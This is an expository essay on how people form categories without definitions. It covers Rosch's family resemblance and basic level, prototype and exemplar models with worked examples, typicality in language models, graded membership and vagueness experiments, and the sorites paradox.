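Suppose a house contains eight chairs, two sofas and eight tables. The chairs and sofas have backs, and the chairs and tables have legs. Eight of the ten things with backs are chairs, so the cue validity of a back for "chair" is 0.8. Eight of the sixteen things with legs are chairs, so the cue validity of legs is 0.5.

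Rosch and colleagues calculate a category's cue validity by adding up the values for its attributes, which gives 1.3 for "chair". The total can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. If half the chairs are kitchen chairs, the total for "kitchen chair" is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. It is lower because a back and legs do little to distinguish a kitchen chair from other chairs.

Everything in the house with a back is furniture, and so is everything with legs, so "furniture" scores 1 for each attribute and 2 in total. By that calculation, the broadest category would always do at least as well as the narrower ones. Rosch and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only attributes that are common to a category's members. Tables have no backs and these sofas have no legs, so neither attribute counts towards "furniture" and its total is zero. This rule is reasonable, since we learn little about an object's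 parts from hearing only that it is furniture. But the basic level then scores highest partly because of which attributes the researchers chose to count.

Birds shared 14 attributes, and narrower kinds of bird averaged only 16. Trees shared ten and fish eight. The result for birds surprised Rosch and colleagues, who had followed anthropologists studying how people name plants and animals and expected the basic level to be that of "eagle" and "sparrow". "Bird" and "furniture" often appear together as examples of words without definitions, but birds evidently have much more in common than pieces of furniture do.

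Some of the 14 attributes may not be true of every bird. The students were responding to the word "bird" and may have been thinking of robins. As a check, two paid participants each described 20 different birds from books of pictures and stamps, and their lists closely matched the students'. But an attribute counted if it came up for six of the 20 birds, so penguins could still have lacked several of the attributes.

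The basic level also depends on what people know. Rosch and colleagues wondered whether a fish expert could list enough about trout, bass and salmon to make those the basic categories. Lupyan reports that bird experts can identify a bird's species as easily as they can identify it as a bird, which suggests that expertise does have such an effect.

### What people leave off their lists

An attribute missing from the students' lists may still be true of every member of a category. Students with 90 seconds to describe a sofa will not write down everything they know about it, and they are unlikely to mention that it is bigger than a shoe or that it would burn. Rosch and Mervis's judges corrected some of these omissions, but they could add an attribute to an item only if a student had listed it for at least one other item.

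A much larger study, *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), shows how much people leave out when they list an object's features. Most people list a long neck for giraffes and swans and for little else, but when asked directly, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have long necks too. Checking every feature against every object would take human volunteers too long, so the researchers used two language models. They checked about 8,200 features that people had listed against 786 everyday objects, some 6.4 million pairings in all. The average number of features per object rose from about 20 to about 700, and the share of features belonging to just one object fell from 78% to 5%.

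Some of the added features are probably mistakes, but the models did well on pairings that human judges had agreed on unanimously. The longer lists also matched people's sense of similarity better. The researchers picked cases where the two sets of lists differed on which of two things was more like a third, such as whether an accordion is more like a flute or a geyser. In 86% of these cases, the majority of students chose the answer that matched the longer lists.

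These results weaken the claim that members of a category like furniture have almost nothing in common. They give much less support to the classical view, because checking for unlisted similarities among chairs, lamps and rugs also turns up similarities between furniture and everything else, as the duck and the cello illustrate. Suresh and colleagues were not looking for definitions, and a longer list of shared features does not amount to a definition.

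Rosch and Mervis's method could not have ruled out definitions, because they looked for single attributes common to all members and would have missed a rule such as "any three of these four". They concede that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent defining attributes for a category. Their evidence is stronger against the idea that people who use a word like "furniture" have a short list of defining features in mind, since hundreds of students came up with hardly any candidates.

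The features may also not be independent of the categories. Rosch later suggested that we may see a bird's wings as a separate part of its body partly because we already have the category "bird". She maintained that wings and feathers do go together in the world as we perceive it, however we come to pick them out. Features can also be vague. When Suresh and colleagues asked people whether particular objects had particular features, people disagreed about roughly 40% of the pairs. A definition that mentions a feature people disagree about will leave them disagreeing about the category too.

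### Ideals

A family-resemblance score treats the item that has most in common with the rest of its category as the best example, which is wrong for some categories. Barsalou (1985), in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*, studied ordinary categories and categories people form to serve a goal, and found that typicality also depends on how close an item comes to an ideal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories* gives the example of foods to eat on a diet. The ideal diet food has no calories, though few if any diet foods meet that standard. A food with an average number of calories for the category would resemble the others more closely than one with fewer, but would be a worse example.

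Lupyan describes a similar pattern for things to take from one's home in a fire, which people rank by how valuable and irreplaceable they are. A passport, a photograph album and a cat have little else in common. A goal links the members of each of these categories, but a student listing attributes for only the word "cat" would be unlikely to mention it.

Later studies found that ideals also help to determine typicality in ordinary categories. Rosch and Mervis did not measure ideals, so their high correlations for real objects are harder to interpret. A car may be a typical vehicle because it has a lot in common with trucks and buses, or because it is good at getting people where they want to go. The results for letter strings are easier to interpret because the strings had no purpose, and so no ideal to meet. Students still found some of them better examples than others.

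## How can a mind sort things without a definition?

No letter appeared in all of Rosch and Mervis's letter strings, so the students who learned them could not have relied on a shared letter. Psychologists have two main theories of what people do in cases like this. In a prototype model, the learner builds a summary of the category's usual features and compares each new item with that summary. In an exemplar model, the learner remembers individual members of the category and compares each new item with all of them, without making a summary.

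### Two ways to sort a beetle

Suppose someone has learned to tell two kinds of beetle apart by length alone. The A beetles she has seen were 1, 2 and 9 millimetres long, and the B beetles were 5, 6 and 7. She now finds one that is 8.5 millimetres long. Both models need a rule that turns distance into similarity, and a common one is:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

Here exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Two things that match exactly have a similarity of 1, and the figure shrinks towards zero as they get further apart. The constant c determines how fast it shrinks. The chance that the learner calls the beetle an A is A's share of the total:

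chance of A = similarity to A ÷ (similarity to A + similarity to B)

For the prototype model, we compare the new beetle with the average of each kind, which is 4 millimetres for A and 6 for B. The distances are 4.5 and 2.5. If c is 1, the similarities are 0.011 and 0.082, so the chance of A is 0.011 ÷ 0.093, or about 0.12.

For the exemplar model, we compare it with every beetle she remembers and add up the similarities for each kind.

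| Remembered beetle | Distance from 8.5 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A, 1 mm | 7.5 | 0.001 |
| A, 2 mm | 6.5 | 0.002 |
| A, 9 mm | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| B, 5 mm | 3.5 | 0.030 |
| B, 6 mm | 2.5 | 0.082 |
| B, 7 mm | 1.5 | 0.223 |

The total is about 0.609 for A and 0.335 for B, so the chance of A is about 0.64. Nearly all of A's total comes from the one 9-millimetre beetle.

The prototype model gives every beetle longer than 6 millimetres the same 0.12 chance of being an A, even though the learner has already been told that a 9-millimetre beetle was an A. The exemplar model gives the 9-millimetre beetle a chance of 0.83. A prototype theorist can add a separate memory for items the learner has met before, which accounts for the 9-millimetre beetle but not the new beetle. How much the two models disagree also depends on c. If c is 0.1, distant beetles count almost as much as near ones, and both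 models give A a chance of about 0.45.

Category A is unusual because one member is far from the others. When the members of each category cluster around a single centre, anything close to the average is also close to many remembered members, so the models tend to agree. Rosch and Mervis's typicality data cannot distinguish between the models either. In the invented example of four vehicles, the car scored 7 when we added up the weights of its attributes, which amounts to comparing it with a summary. We get the same score by counting the attributes it shares with each vehicle: three with itself, three with the truck, one with the bicycle and none with the sled.

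That equivalence disappears if close matches count for disproportionately more than distant ones, as they do in the exemplar model that Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*. The model scores each feature as 1 if two items match on it and as a number between 0 and 1 if they don't, then multiplies the scores to get the overall similarity. If a mismatch counts as 0.3, an item that differs from one stored example in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.3 + 0.027, or about 0.33. An item that differs from both in two features has a total of 0.09 + 0.09, or 0.18, although there are four mismatches in each case. Medin and Schaffer also liked the rule because it lets one crucial difference outweigh any number of resemblances, as when people judge that a mannequin is not a person even though it looks like one in many ways.

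Robert Nosofsky extended their theory in 1986 to features that vary continuously, such as length. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explains that adding up the distances on each dimension in the exponential formula gives the same kind of multiplication, since exp(−(a + b)) equals exp(−a) × exp(−b).

### Patterns nobody had seen

The best-known evidence for prototypes comes from Michael Posner and Steven Keele's *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968). Posner and Keele started with a few arrangements of dots, the prototypes, and made many distorted versions of each by moving the dots at random. Participants learned to sort the distorted versions into categories without seeing the prototypes. Lupyan reports that they then sorted the prototypes better than they sorted new distortions, and almost as accurately as the patterns they had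 studied.

The participants seem to have averaged the patterns without being asked to. In their abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reproduces, Posner and Keele write that it is unclear whether people extract the prototype while learning or only when they first see it in the test.

Later experiments seemed to favour a stored prototype. Over several days or weeks, people's accuracy fell faster on the studied patterns than on the prototypes, as if they had kept a summary while forgetting the patterns it came from. Medin and Schaffer thought that an exemplar model could explain both results. A prototype is usually close to many of the studied patterns, so it resembles much of what the learner remembers. They treated forgetting as a process that makes remembered items less distinct from everything else, which corresponds to a smaller c in the beetle formula.

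A small example shows how this works. Suppose the learner has seen members of a category at 3, 4, 6 and 7 on some scale, but nothing at their average of 5. Leaving any rival category aside, these are the summed similarities to the four remembered items:

| Test item | Soon after learning (c = 1) | After forgetting (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| The four studied items, on average | 1.49 | 2.93 |
| The unseen average, at 5 | 1.01 | 2.98 |
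| Another new item, at 8 | 0.53 | 2.31 |

Soon after learning, the studied items score highest, followed by the unseen average and then the other new item, which is the order Posner and Keele found. After forgetting, all the totals rise because everything seems more alike, and the unseen average scores slightly higher than the studied items, even though the model never stored an average.

Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, took the idea further with a computer simulation that kept a separate record of every experience, even repeated encounters with the same thing. Every record responds to a cue at once, in proportion to the cube of its similarity to the cue. A record with a similarity of 0.8 responds 64 times as strongly as one with a similarity of 0.2. The features that the active records share reinforce one another, and their peculiarities tend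 to cancel out. Given only a category's name, the simulation can produce something very like the category's prototype. So a person who can picture a typical bird need not have stored that picture.

Experiments with dot patterns also provide some evidence that people remember individual items. Lupyan notes that people tend to sort and recognise patterns they have seen before more accurately, whereas they should do best on the prototype if they kept only a summary. Prototype theorists therefore have to allow for some memory of particular cases, as Posner and Keele did.

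### Nine cards

As the dot patterns fit both models, Medin and Schaffer designed a task for which the predictions differ. They used cards with simple shapes that were red or green, triangles or circles, large or small, and one or two in number. If we write 1 for the value of each feature that is more common in category A, and 0 for the other value, the nine cards were:

- A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
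- B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

The prototype of A is 1111, which no one saw during training. The card 1110 differs from it in one feature, and 1010 differs in that same feature and one more. A prototype model therefore cannot predict that 1010 will be easier than 1110, however much weight it gives to each feature.

In the exemplar model, a card's close neighbours matter most. The card 1110 differs in a single feature from one other A card and from two B cards, so it is easy to put in the wrong category. The card 1010 has two such neighbours in A and none in B. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the chance of a correct answer is about 0.71 for 1110 and 0.85 for 1010.

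The 32 volunteers made more errors on 1110 (4.9 on average) than on 1010 (3.3), as the exemplar model predicts. In a later test without feedback, they were again somewhat more accurate and confident about 1010, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

This is good evidence that people *can* sort by remembered examples, but weaker evidence that they sort birds that way. The volunteers saw only nine cards, up to 16 times each, and were corrected after every mistake, so it made sense to learn the cards one by one. Someone who has seen thousands of birds can hardly do the same. The volunteers' memories were also not very exact. They recognised 99% of the old cards, but also said they had seen 87% of the new ones. An exemplar model can still work with such memories, because it needs only enough stored detail to favour one category over another.

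People with amnesia pose a harder problem for the idea that sorting depends on remembered examples. *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* reviews experiments in which they were much worse than other people at recognising dot patterns they had studied, but not significantly worse at sorting new patterns into members and non-members of a category. According to the review, exemplar models can accommodate a larger impairment in recognition than in sorting, since recognition may need more detail. It is harder to explain how one person could sort better than chance while recognising nothing. People may learn the category during the test. The members in the test resemble one another, so an attentive person could pick them out as a group without remembering anything from before.

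People may well use both methods. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, a 2022 brain-imaging study of dot patterns, reports evidence of both. A child who has seen one penguin presumably has only that penguin to compare others with, whereas an adult who has seen countless sparrows has forgotten almost all of them as individuals. For the question of definitions, it matters less which method is more common, because either would explain how someone could sort most things reliably, hesitate over a few, and be unable to state a rule.

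### A guppy is a good pet fish

A guppy is a very good example of a pet fish, but not a very good example of a fish or a pet. People are more likely to think of a trout or a salmon as a fish, and a guppy is a poor example of a pet compared to a dog or a cat. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used this case to argue against prototype theory in *On the Adequacy of Prototype Theory as a Theory of Concepts* (1981).

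They were attacking one way of combining prototypes, which comes from fuzzy logic. In fuzzy logic, a thing can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1, and it belongs to the combination of two sets only as much as it belongs to the one it fits less well. If a guppy scores 0.5 as a fish and 0.3 as a pet, this rule gives it 0.3 as a pet fish, but people would rate it far higher. Averaging the two scores doesn't help, because an average can't be higher than both of them.

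In *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish* (1996), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued more broadly that word meanings are not prototypes, because word meanings must combine and prototypes do not. People can understand any number of phrases they have never heard before, and they seem to do so by working out the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the words and the grammar. Definitions can combine in this way, since a pet fish is anything that meets the conditions for being a pet and the conditions for being a fish. Word meanings can also combine under the atomism that Fodor defended, on which "pet" and "fish" contribute only what they refer to.

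Fodor had also pointed out that many phrases have no prototype. We know exactly what it takes to be a grandmother most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists, but few of us have any idea what such grandmothers are usually like.

The psychologist James Hampton replied that people combine the features of two prototypes rather than the scores. In his account, someone who hears "pet fish" starts with the usual features of pets and of fish, then resolves the conflicts. Pets are often furry and affectionate, but fish can't be, so the listener drops those features. Many fish live in the sea, but a pet has to live with its owner, so the listener imagines the fish in a tank. A guppy fits the result well. Hampton also found cases where people depart from the logic of definitions. Some people who would not call chess a sport will accept it as a "sport which is a game". They could not consistently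 say this if they were checking two sets of conditions, but they might if they were matching chess against a blend of typical sports and typical games.

However, people know about the tank from seeing pet fish or working out how to keep one, not from their prototypes of a pet and a fish. Hampton accepts that background knowledge contributes such features, but Fodor and Lepore would say that this concedes their point, since the meaning of the whole no longer comes from the meanings of the parts alone. An exemplar model has a similar difficulty. It handles guppies easily if the listener remembers some pet fish, but it can't handle a pet squid in the same way because she has no examples to remember.

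The objection is strong against the view that a prototype *is* the meaning of a word, but much weaker against the view that people use prototypes or examples to sort things. A person can know that a guppy is both a pet and a fish without thinking it typical of either.

### Which features count?

Lupyan's examples of combined phrases suggest how much people rely on their knowledge of how things work. People know that a chocolate cake contains chocolate and that a birthday cake is for a birthday. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985) that people rely on such knowledge for single concepts too. Like McGinn, they worried that resemblance is too easy to find. Plums and lawnmowers, for instance, both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and both weigh less than 10,001. Murphy and Medin thought that people decide which features count by using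 theories about the world, in a loose sense of "theory" that includes everyday beliefs about causes and purposes.

Another of their examples is a man at a party who jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. Onlookers conclude that he is drunk, even if they have never seen a drunk person do this. Jumping into pools is probably not on their list of features of drunkenness, but they classify him as drunk because that would explain what he did.

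Theories may also explain why some features seem to belong together. Lupyan observes that wings, beaks and feathers make up our idea of a bird, but eyes, feet and skin do not, although birds have those too. This is partly because wings help to tell birds from other animals and eyes don't. According to the theory view, the rest of the explanation is that people know what wings are for.

Defenders of similarity have a partial answer, since their models allow some features to count for more than others. In Medin and Schaffer's model, a mismatch on a feature reduces similarity more when the learner is attending to that feature. Someone who has to tell birds from mammals will soon find that attending to wings prevents mistakes and attending to eyes does not, even if she doesn't know how flight works. But she can't discover in this way which features to consider in the first place. In Medin and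 Schaffer's experiments, the researchers had already chosen the four features on the cards. According to Wills, in *Models of Categorization*, the main formal models deal with adults sorting abstract shapes, in situations where prior knowledge is unlikely to make much difference. Their success there does not show that similarity would be enough without prior knowledge for categories like birds or drunkenness.

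However, people can't use a theory of drunkenness to classify anyone without some evidence. The onlookers at the pool could see that the man was behaving strangely, and they would have been less sure he was drunk if he had been carrying a lifebelt. Murphy and Medin's argument is best read as explaining where the relevant features and their weights come from, not as a complete alternative to comparison. It also makes the dilemma about listing similarities less threatening, because people's beliefs about the world, which they can revise, can limit which similarities count without a fixed formula.

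### Sorting when nobody has named the groups

In all the learning experiments so far, the experimenter chose the categories. Rosch expected that people left to themselves would form similar categories, with the likely prototypes at their centres. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987) tried to observe this in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* and were surprised by the result.

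The researchers drew ten cartoon animals that varied in four features: a round or angular head, four or eight legs, spots or stripes, and a long or short tail. Two of the animals differed from each other in all four features, and each of the other eight differed from one of those two in a single feature. The animals therefore formed two families of five, each with a prototype and four close variants, but no feature was common to all five members of a family. They asked students to divide the animals into two equal groups in a way that seemed natural or sensible.

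Every student sorted by a single feature, for example by putting the four-legged animals in one group and the eight-legged ones in the other, and none found the families. They could not have been trying to make the groups as coherent as possible overall, because the families would have been more coherent. If all features count equally, each animal in the family arrangement shares on average 3.2 more features with its own group than with the other group, compared with only 2.0 when people sort by one feature.

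Medin and colleagues then tried to make the families easier to find. They gave the animals six varying features instead of four and drew each long tail differently, just as wings differ between real bird species. In some versions they told students to use all the features, and in others they replaced the animals with descriptions of people's characters. Students still almost never sorted by family resemblance.

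These results are a problem for the view that similarity alone explains why we have the categories we do. Given a free choice, people made groups with a necessary and sufficient condition, which fits the classical view. But the task may have encouraged this. Students had to sort ten drawings into two equal piles and then explain their choice, and a single feature such as number of legs makes both easy. Children learning the word "bird" don't have to invent a grouping, because adults have already made it for them. Rosch and Mervis's experiments with letter strings show that people can learn a family-resemblance category from others, even if few would invent one.

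In later experiments in the same series, people did give up sorting by one feature when some of the features went together, especially if they could see how one might cause another. When the researchers supplied knowledge that connected the features, sorting by family resemblance became fairly common. In the first set of cartoons, nothing connected an angular head to a short tail. In real birds, wings, feathers and light bones all have to do with flight, and people know at least some of this. Someone who groups animals by what lets them fly will often produce a family-resemblance category without aiming at one, because the signs of flight rarely all appear in every case. Medin and colleagues suspected that their students were sorting in this way, and found no evidence that they preferred overall resemblance as such.

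### Typicality in language models

Language models learn mostly from text, so testing them can show how much of this structure is learnable without seeing or handling anything. According to Lupyan, their typicality ratings resemble people's, and they rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Earlier results were uneven. In *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, Heyman and Heyman (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for ratings and found an average correlation with people's of about 0.6, but only 0.19 for birds in one of their data sets. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, the newer model's ratings of how well book descriptions fitted a genre correlated with people's at over 0.90. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) instead measured how close a model's internal code for "robin" was to its code for "bird", which they could not do for closed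 models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The correlations with people's ratings were 0.38 for an older model called BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. These low figures need not contradict Lupyan, because a model can evidently give good ratings without arranging its codes by typicality in this simple way. Models also differ from people when they choose their own examples. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where he could compare them. None of this favours prototypes over exemplars, because a model could have learned which birds are typical from the way people write about them, however those people sort birds.

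## Is belonging to a category a matter of degree?

Prototype and exemplar models both work with degrees of similarity, but this does not by itself show that belonging to a category is a matter of degree. Lupyan thinks it is, psychologically, even if there are technical criteria for what counts as a bird. He points out that people who learn something new about the blood of robins readily assume that it is true of all birds, but are slower to do so if they learn it about penguins. Yet anyone who knows what penguins are would count them as fully as robins, and would say that a cage with three penguins and two robins holds exactly five birds.

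When people give an item a middling rating, or split over whether to include it, there are at least four possible reasons:

- *It is an atypical member.* A penguin is unlike most birds, but it is fully a bird.
- *It is a member to some degree.* An elevator carries people, but only up and down inside a building. Perhaps it is partly a vehicle, and neither "yes" nor "no" is quite right.
- *The speaker is uncertain.* Someone who has never heard of lampreys may have to guess whether a lamprey is a fish.
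- *Speakers disagree.* Half of a group may be sure that chess is a sport and the other half sure that it isn't, without anyone hesitating.

A category can have atypical members, and speakers can be unsure or disagree about what belongs to it, even if each speaker's category has a sharp boundary. Atypical members, uncertainty and disagreement therefore don't show that belonging is a matter of degree, which would require some things to be only partly members.

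### Better and worse odd numbers

Typicality ratings once looked like strong evidence against definitions. If "bird" were defined by a set of conditions, all birds would meet them equally, and it would make no sense to call one bird a better example than another. But people rate robins as better examples than penguins, which seemed to show that "bird" could not have a definition.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though "odd number" has an exact definition. Graded ratings of birds therefore don't show whether "bird" has a definition. Rosch and Mervis's feature lists are still evidence against strict definitions, because the shortage of features common to all furniture doesn't depend on typicality ratings.

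People may grade odd numbers only because a researcher asks them to, falling back on something like how familiar each number is. If so, their ratings of birds would also be less informative.

Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, found that people also make mistakes when they only have to say whether something belongs to a category. Some educated adults classified 798 as odd, perhaps because two of its three digits are odd. As with the mistakes about triangles with unequal sides, people made these without time pressure, even when they could state the rule in full. According to Barncard (2013), in *Even or odd*, almost all adults understand that only the last digit matters. Still, a sizeable minority believed that 400 is more even than 798.

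This is good evidence that people compare things with familiar examples even when they know a definition. But it doesn't mean that 798 is slightly odd. The number is divisible by two, so the people who called it odd were wrong.

### A threshold on similarity

Osherson and Smith argued in 1997 that typicality and membership must have different psychological sources, because robins are more typical birds than penguins but both are fully birds. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, replies that both could come from similarity. A teacher can similarly use the same marks to rank students and to decide who passes, so a student with 95 ranks above a student with 60 even though both have fully passed.

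In Hampton's model, membership is like a pass mark for similarity, except that the pass mark is blurred. Below a lower limit L, an item is not a member at all, and above an upper limit H, it is fully a member. Between the limits, membership rises smoothly with the item's similarity S to the category:

lower half of the zone: membership = 2 × ((S − L) ÷ (H − L))²

upper half of the zone: membership = 1 − 2 × ((H − S) ÷ (H − L))²

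Here are some invented figures for "vehicle", with L at 3 and H at 7.

| Item | Similarity | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 9 | 1 |
| Boat | 7.5 | 1 |
| Skates | 6 | 0.875 |
| Elevator | 5 | 0.5 |
| Escalator | 4 | 0.125 |
| Chair | 2 | 0 |

Typicality keeps rising with the scores in the similarity column, so a car is a more typical vehicle than a boat, but membership stops rising at a score of 7, so the boat is just as much a vehicle as the car.

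McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton students whether each of 540 items belonged to a category (for example, whether an apple is a fruit), and asked another 24 students to rate how typical each item was of its category. To test the model, Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the data for 482 of these items and found that typicality predicted about 86% of the variation in how many students said yes. Some answers were easy to predict, because the lists included pairs like "bee" and "bird". But for the 324 items on which between 5% and 95% of students said yes, the correlation between the model's predictions and the students' answers was still 0.85.

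The model was badly wrong about 36 pairs. Students were less willing to call whales, porpoises and seals fish than the typicality ratings predicted, and more willing to call tomatoes and olives fruit. Some of the other exceptions are less of a problem for the model. People may give a lamprey a low rating because they have never heard of it, and a fever may seem typical of disease because it is a symptom of many diseases. The whale is a more serious problem. It looks like a fish, but many students evidently knew that it isn't one and relied on this more when classifying it than when rating it. Hampton suggests that people may give more weight to appearance when they judge typicality. This is plausible, but if the weights can change between tasks, typicality and membership no longer come from a single measure of similarity.

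Lance Rips had found another case where people put an object in a different category from the one it resembles more. He asked people to imagine, for example, a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across all his examples, people judged the object more similar to the thing with a fixed size, like the quarter, in 69% of answers, but more likely to be the thing that varies, like the pizza, in 63%. Hampton replies that the threshold for membership can be stricter for quarters than for pizzas, so something quite similar to a quarter still isn't one. He also notes that a later study reproduced the difference only when participants were thinking aloud.

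Hampton does not apply his model to words with explicit definitions, such as "prime number" or "grandmother". A woman whose child has a child is a grandmother whether or not she has white hair and bakes cookies. This exception is reasonable, but it means that we cannot use the model to determine which words have definitions. If people know a definition of "bird" and apply it, then "bird" is also an exception.

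### Bookends and chess

McCloskey and Glucksberg brought their 30 students back about a month later to classify the same 540 items. Both times, the students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. But they disagreed about moderately typical items, such as bookends, and often changed their answers the second time. Égré's *Vagueness* (2026) mentions the elevator as another item on which people disagreed and changed their answers.

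In 1973, the linguist William Labov studied where people draw the line between cups and bowls of different heights and widths. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* that he found different boundaries for different people, and more disagreement about unusual containers than about typical ones. How we use a container also matters. Davies points out in *Places as Fuzzy Locational Categories* that some coffee shops serve drinks in cups as wide as a cereal bowl, but we still call them cups because they have handles and people drink from them. The line may also move if we want to serve a stew.

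McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that everyday categories have no clear boundaries. The repeated test is important for this conclusion, because disagreement alone would not support it. Suppose that 60% of a group says chess is a sport. Everyone in the group might have a firm opinion, in which case nobody would change their answer a month later. Or each person might be undecided and have a 60% chance of saying yes on any occasion. Then the proportion who change their answers would be:

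(0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.48, or 48%

In both cases, two people picked at random from a large group would disagree 48% of the time, so only the second test can distinguish them. According to Hampton, the students' answers fell between these extremes. They changed their minds more often about borderline items, but less often than they disagreed with one another. Some of the disagreement therefore came from stable differences between people, and some from individuals who had no settled answer.

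Hampton warns against treating the 60% as the degree to which chess is a sport. A student who changes her answer about bookends may not think that they are partly furniture. One day she might think of furniture as anything that furnishes a room, and the next day as the things people sit, sleep and eat on. She could reach a definite answer each time.

Disagreement between people can easily look like vagueness. In 2015 a journalist, Nigel Chiwaya, asked New York residents to draw the boundaries of their neighbourhoods, and more than 12,000 responded. They agreed about the centre of Williamsburg but not about its edges. If we laid all their maps on top of one another, Williamsburg would fade out gradually, even though each resident had drawn a line. Davies describes the survey and warns that most research on places has pooled people's answers in this way, making disagreement look like vagueness.

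### Five men in a line-up

In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier (2011) avoided this problem by asking the same people several questions about one borderline case. They showed 76 students a picture of five men whose heights ranged from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6. For each man, the students marked four statements true or false, or chose "can't tell". These were their answers for the man in the middle, who was 5 feet 11 inches, or about 180 centimetres:

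| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

"Tall and not tall" is a contradiction in standard logic, but more students accepted it than rejected it. They accepted it mostly for the man of middling height, so they were not just confused by the wording. Disagreement between students cannot explain the result either, because twenty-two of them said both that the man was tall and not tall and that he was neither tall nor not tall. Eleven students rejected "he is tall" and "he is not tall" separately but accepted "he is tall and not tall". An abstract on Stockholm University's website cites several other experiments in which people accepted sentences like these.

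People say similar things outside experiments. Someone who looks out at a fine drizzle may say that it is and isn't raining, and we understand that she means something in between. Alxatib and Pelletier explain the students' answers in a similar way. On its own, "tall" suggests clearly tall, and "not tall" suggests clearly not tall, so a student can reject both for a man of middling height. Nobody could be both tall and not tall in that strict sense, so a charitable listener looks for a looser sense, in which the man is tall by some reasonable standards and not by others.

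The experiment may have encouraged this. Each student judged all four statements about each man, with no unrelated questions in between, and may have assumed that the odd statements had to mean something. Still, if the students had thought tallness had a sharp boundary, they would have had little reason to look for another meaning. They could have marked the contradiction false and chosen "can't tell" for the rest.

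### One word, several finches

Speakers may also attach different concepts to the same word. As *Avoiding Conflict* explains, the philosopher Diego Marconi expected such differences where some people have specialist knowledge, but thought speakers understand words like "spoon" in much the same way.

Marti and colleagues tested common words for animals, such as "finch", and the names of American politicians. They gave each of 1,799 people one word or name and asked 36 questions about it, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered the questions twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time. The researchers report that agreement between people averaged only 50%, but this figure may not be comparable with the 88%. When there are only two possible answers, even an evenly split group agrees about half the time, yet they report agreement as low as 33%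 for some words or names, so they must have used something other than a simple count of matching answers.

The researchers also used a statistical model to group people who gave similar answers, allowing for some inconsistency in each person's answers. This produced between five and 13 groups for each animal and between nine and 19 for each politician. The chance that two people were in the same group was only 14% for some animals but as high as 70% for others. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered questions about features and again fell into several groups. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, for example, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful.

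Participants also underestimated how much they differed. They tended to expect about two-thirds of people to give the same answer as they did, even when hardly anyone did. They expected more agreement on the questions where nearly everyone agreed.

People who think about finches differently may still agree about which birds are finches. For example, two birdwatchers could identify the same birds in a wood as finches but disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Marti and colleagues measured differences in how people think about animals, which may or may not affect where people draw the boundary of a word. McCloskey and Glucksberg, whose results are more direct evidence about boundaries, found that people agreed about the clear cases.

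### The paradox of the heap

In the fourth century BCE, Eubulides of Miletus devised the sorites paradox, a puzzle about words without clear boundaries, named after the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of wheat make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap still leaves a heap. If we apply this rule 9,999 times, we conclude that a single grain is a heap, which is false. By the same reasoning, we can start with a tall man, subtract a tenth of a millimetre at a time, and conclude that a man one metre in height is tall.

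Many philosophers reject the second statement, but they have to explain why it seems true. In theories of degrees of truth, such as fuzzy logic, it is very nearly true. Suppose that "this is a heap" is completely true of ten thousand grains and loses 0.0001 of its truth with each grain we take away. Each step of the argument is then almost perfectly reliable, but the losses add up until the conclusion is almost completely false.

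Fuzzy logic also implies that if a man is tall to degree 0.5, it is half true that he is tall and not tall. Osherson and Smith thought this absurd because a contradiction should be completely false. It looks less absurd given that 45% of Alxatib and Pelletier's students accepted "tall and not tall". However, only 25% accepted "not tall", and by the same rule that made the guppy a poor pet fish, "tall and not tall" can never be truer than "not tall". The share of people who accept a statement is not its degree of truth, but a defender of the rule still has to explain why more students accepted the statement that can't be truer.

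*Supervaluation* keeps ordinary truth and falsehood but considers all the reasonable ways of making a word precise. Suppose "tall" has only three, with minimum heights of 177, 180 and 182 centimetres. A man of 185 centimetres is tall on all three, so "he is tall" is true. A man of 170 centimetres is tall on none of them, so it is false. A man of 179 centimetres is tall on only one, so it is neither true nor false. "Heap" works the same way. However we make the word precise, taking away one grain destroys the heap at some point, so the second statement in the paradox is false. But that point differs from one way to another, so nobody can say which grain makes the difference.

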